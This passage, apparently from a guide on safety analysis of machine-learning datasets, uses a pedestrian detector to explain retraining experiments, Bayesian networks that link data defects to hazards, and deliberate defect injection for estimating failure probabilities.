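Retraining can test a proportion if the team separates it from the number of images. In the earlier example, 20,000 extra daytime pedestrians halved the share of pedestrians seen at night. The team could train on three versions:

| Version | Night | Day | Share at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 15,000 | 25% |
| B | 5,000 | 35,000 | 12.5% |
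| C | 2,500 | 17,500 | 12.5% |

If A and B miss the same number of people at night and C misses more, the number of night images matters. If B and C miss the same number and A misses fewer, the share of night images matters.

### Linking defects to hazards with probabilities

When several defects could explain a failure, Qi and colleagues suggest using a Bayesian network to estimate which is the most likely. This is a diagram in which arrows connect uncertain events, and each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of outcomes of the events that point to it. In their example, the arrows run from security threats to causes and then to mitigations, and the probabilities are only illustrative. They expect experts to supply the real ones but give no method for obtaining them, and they call practical use of the network an open challenge.

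For an investigation, it is easier to draw the arrows from data defects to model errors and then to hazards, because experiments can measure the probabilities in that direction. Here is an invented table for the pedestrian detector:

| Too few night images | Missing boxes at night | Chance of too many misses at night |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5% |
| Yes | No | 40% |
| No | Yes | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 90% |

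Suppose 30% of comparable datasets have too few night images and 20% have missing boxes, independently of each other. The overall chance that the detector misses too many people is 26.2%. Datasets with missing boxes account for 13.8 of those percentage points, so if the detector does miss too many people, the probability of missing boxes is 13.8/26.2, or 53%. If the team then finds too few night images, that probability falls to 36%, because the shortage already explains part of the failure.

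The result depends heavily on how common the defects are. If only 5% of datasets had missing boxes, the 53% would fall to 19%. The network therefore needs audits of many real datasets as well as experiments on models. It also needs the probability that a model error becomes a hazard. Dong and colleagues combine HAZOP with fault trees to derive a limit on the model's error rate from a safety target for the whole system, and the same tree could supply that probability.

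### Injecting defects on purpose

Controlled injection of defects can fill the table of effects. The team starts with carefully checked data, introduces a defect at a known rate, trains models with many seeds, and counts how many exceed the safety limit. Several experiments resemble this, including the one that deleted children from the data and the one that used five hospital datasets with different pneumonia rates. But they measured changes in predictions or average performance, not the probability that a newly trained model exceeds a safety limit.

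Measuring that probability takes many runs. If six of ten models fail, the true rate could plausibly be from 31% to 83%. Estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes about 92 runs for each row, or 368 for the small table above. Ten defects would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows and about 94,000 runs. Ilyas and colleagues trained more networks than that, 300,000, but each took 17 seconds to train, and a detector takes far longer.

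A team can shrink the table by assuming that each defect acts independently. If two defects cause a failure 40% and 60% of the time on their own, the chance of failure with both is 1 − 0.6 × 0.4, or 76%. This assumption can hide dangerous combinations, such as label errors combined with a very small group, so the team should still test the pairs it has reason to suspect.

The injected defects must also resemble real ones. Deleting boxes at random would underestimate the harm if real annotators mostly overlook people in dark clothes. The team can use an audit to find the pattern of real errors to copy. The resulting probabilities apply only to the kind of model and training procedure tested, so the team would have to check them again after changing either.

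Injection also complements retraining in the case of the woman in the dark coat. If retraining with the missing boxes restored makes the detector find her, the original failure depended on their omission. If injecting the same defect, by deleting similar boxes from a well-labelled dataset, makes other detectors miss people like her, the omissions are enough to cause the failure there too. The hazard log should record the two results separately, because either can occur without the other.
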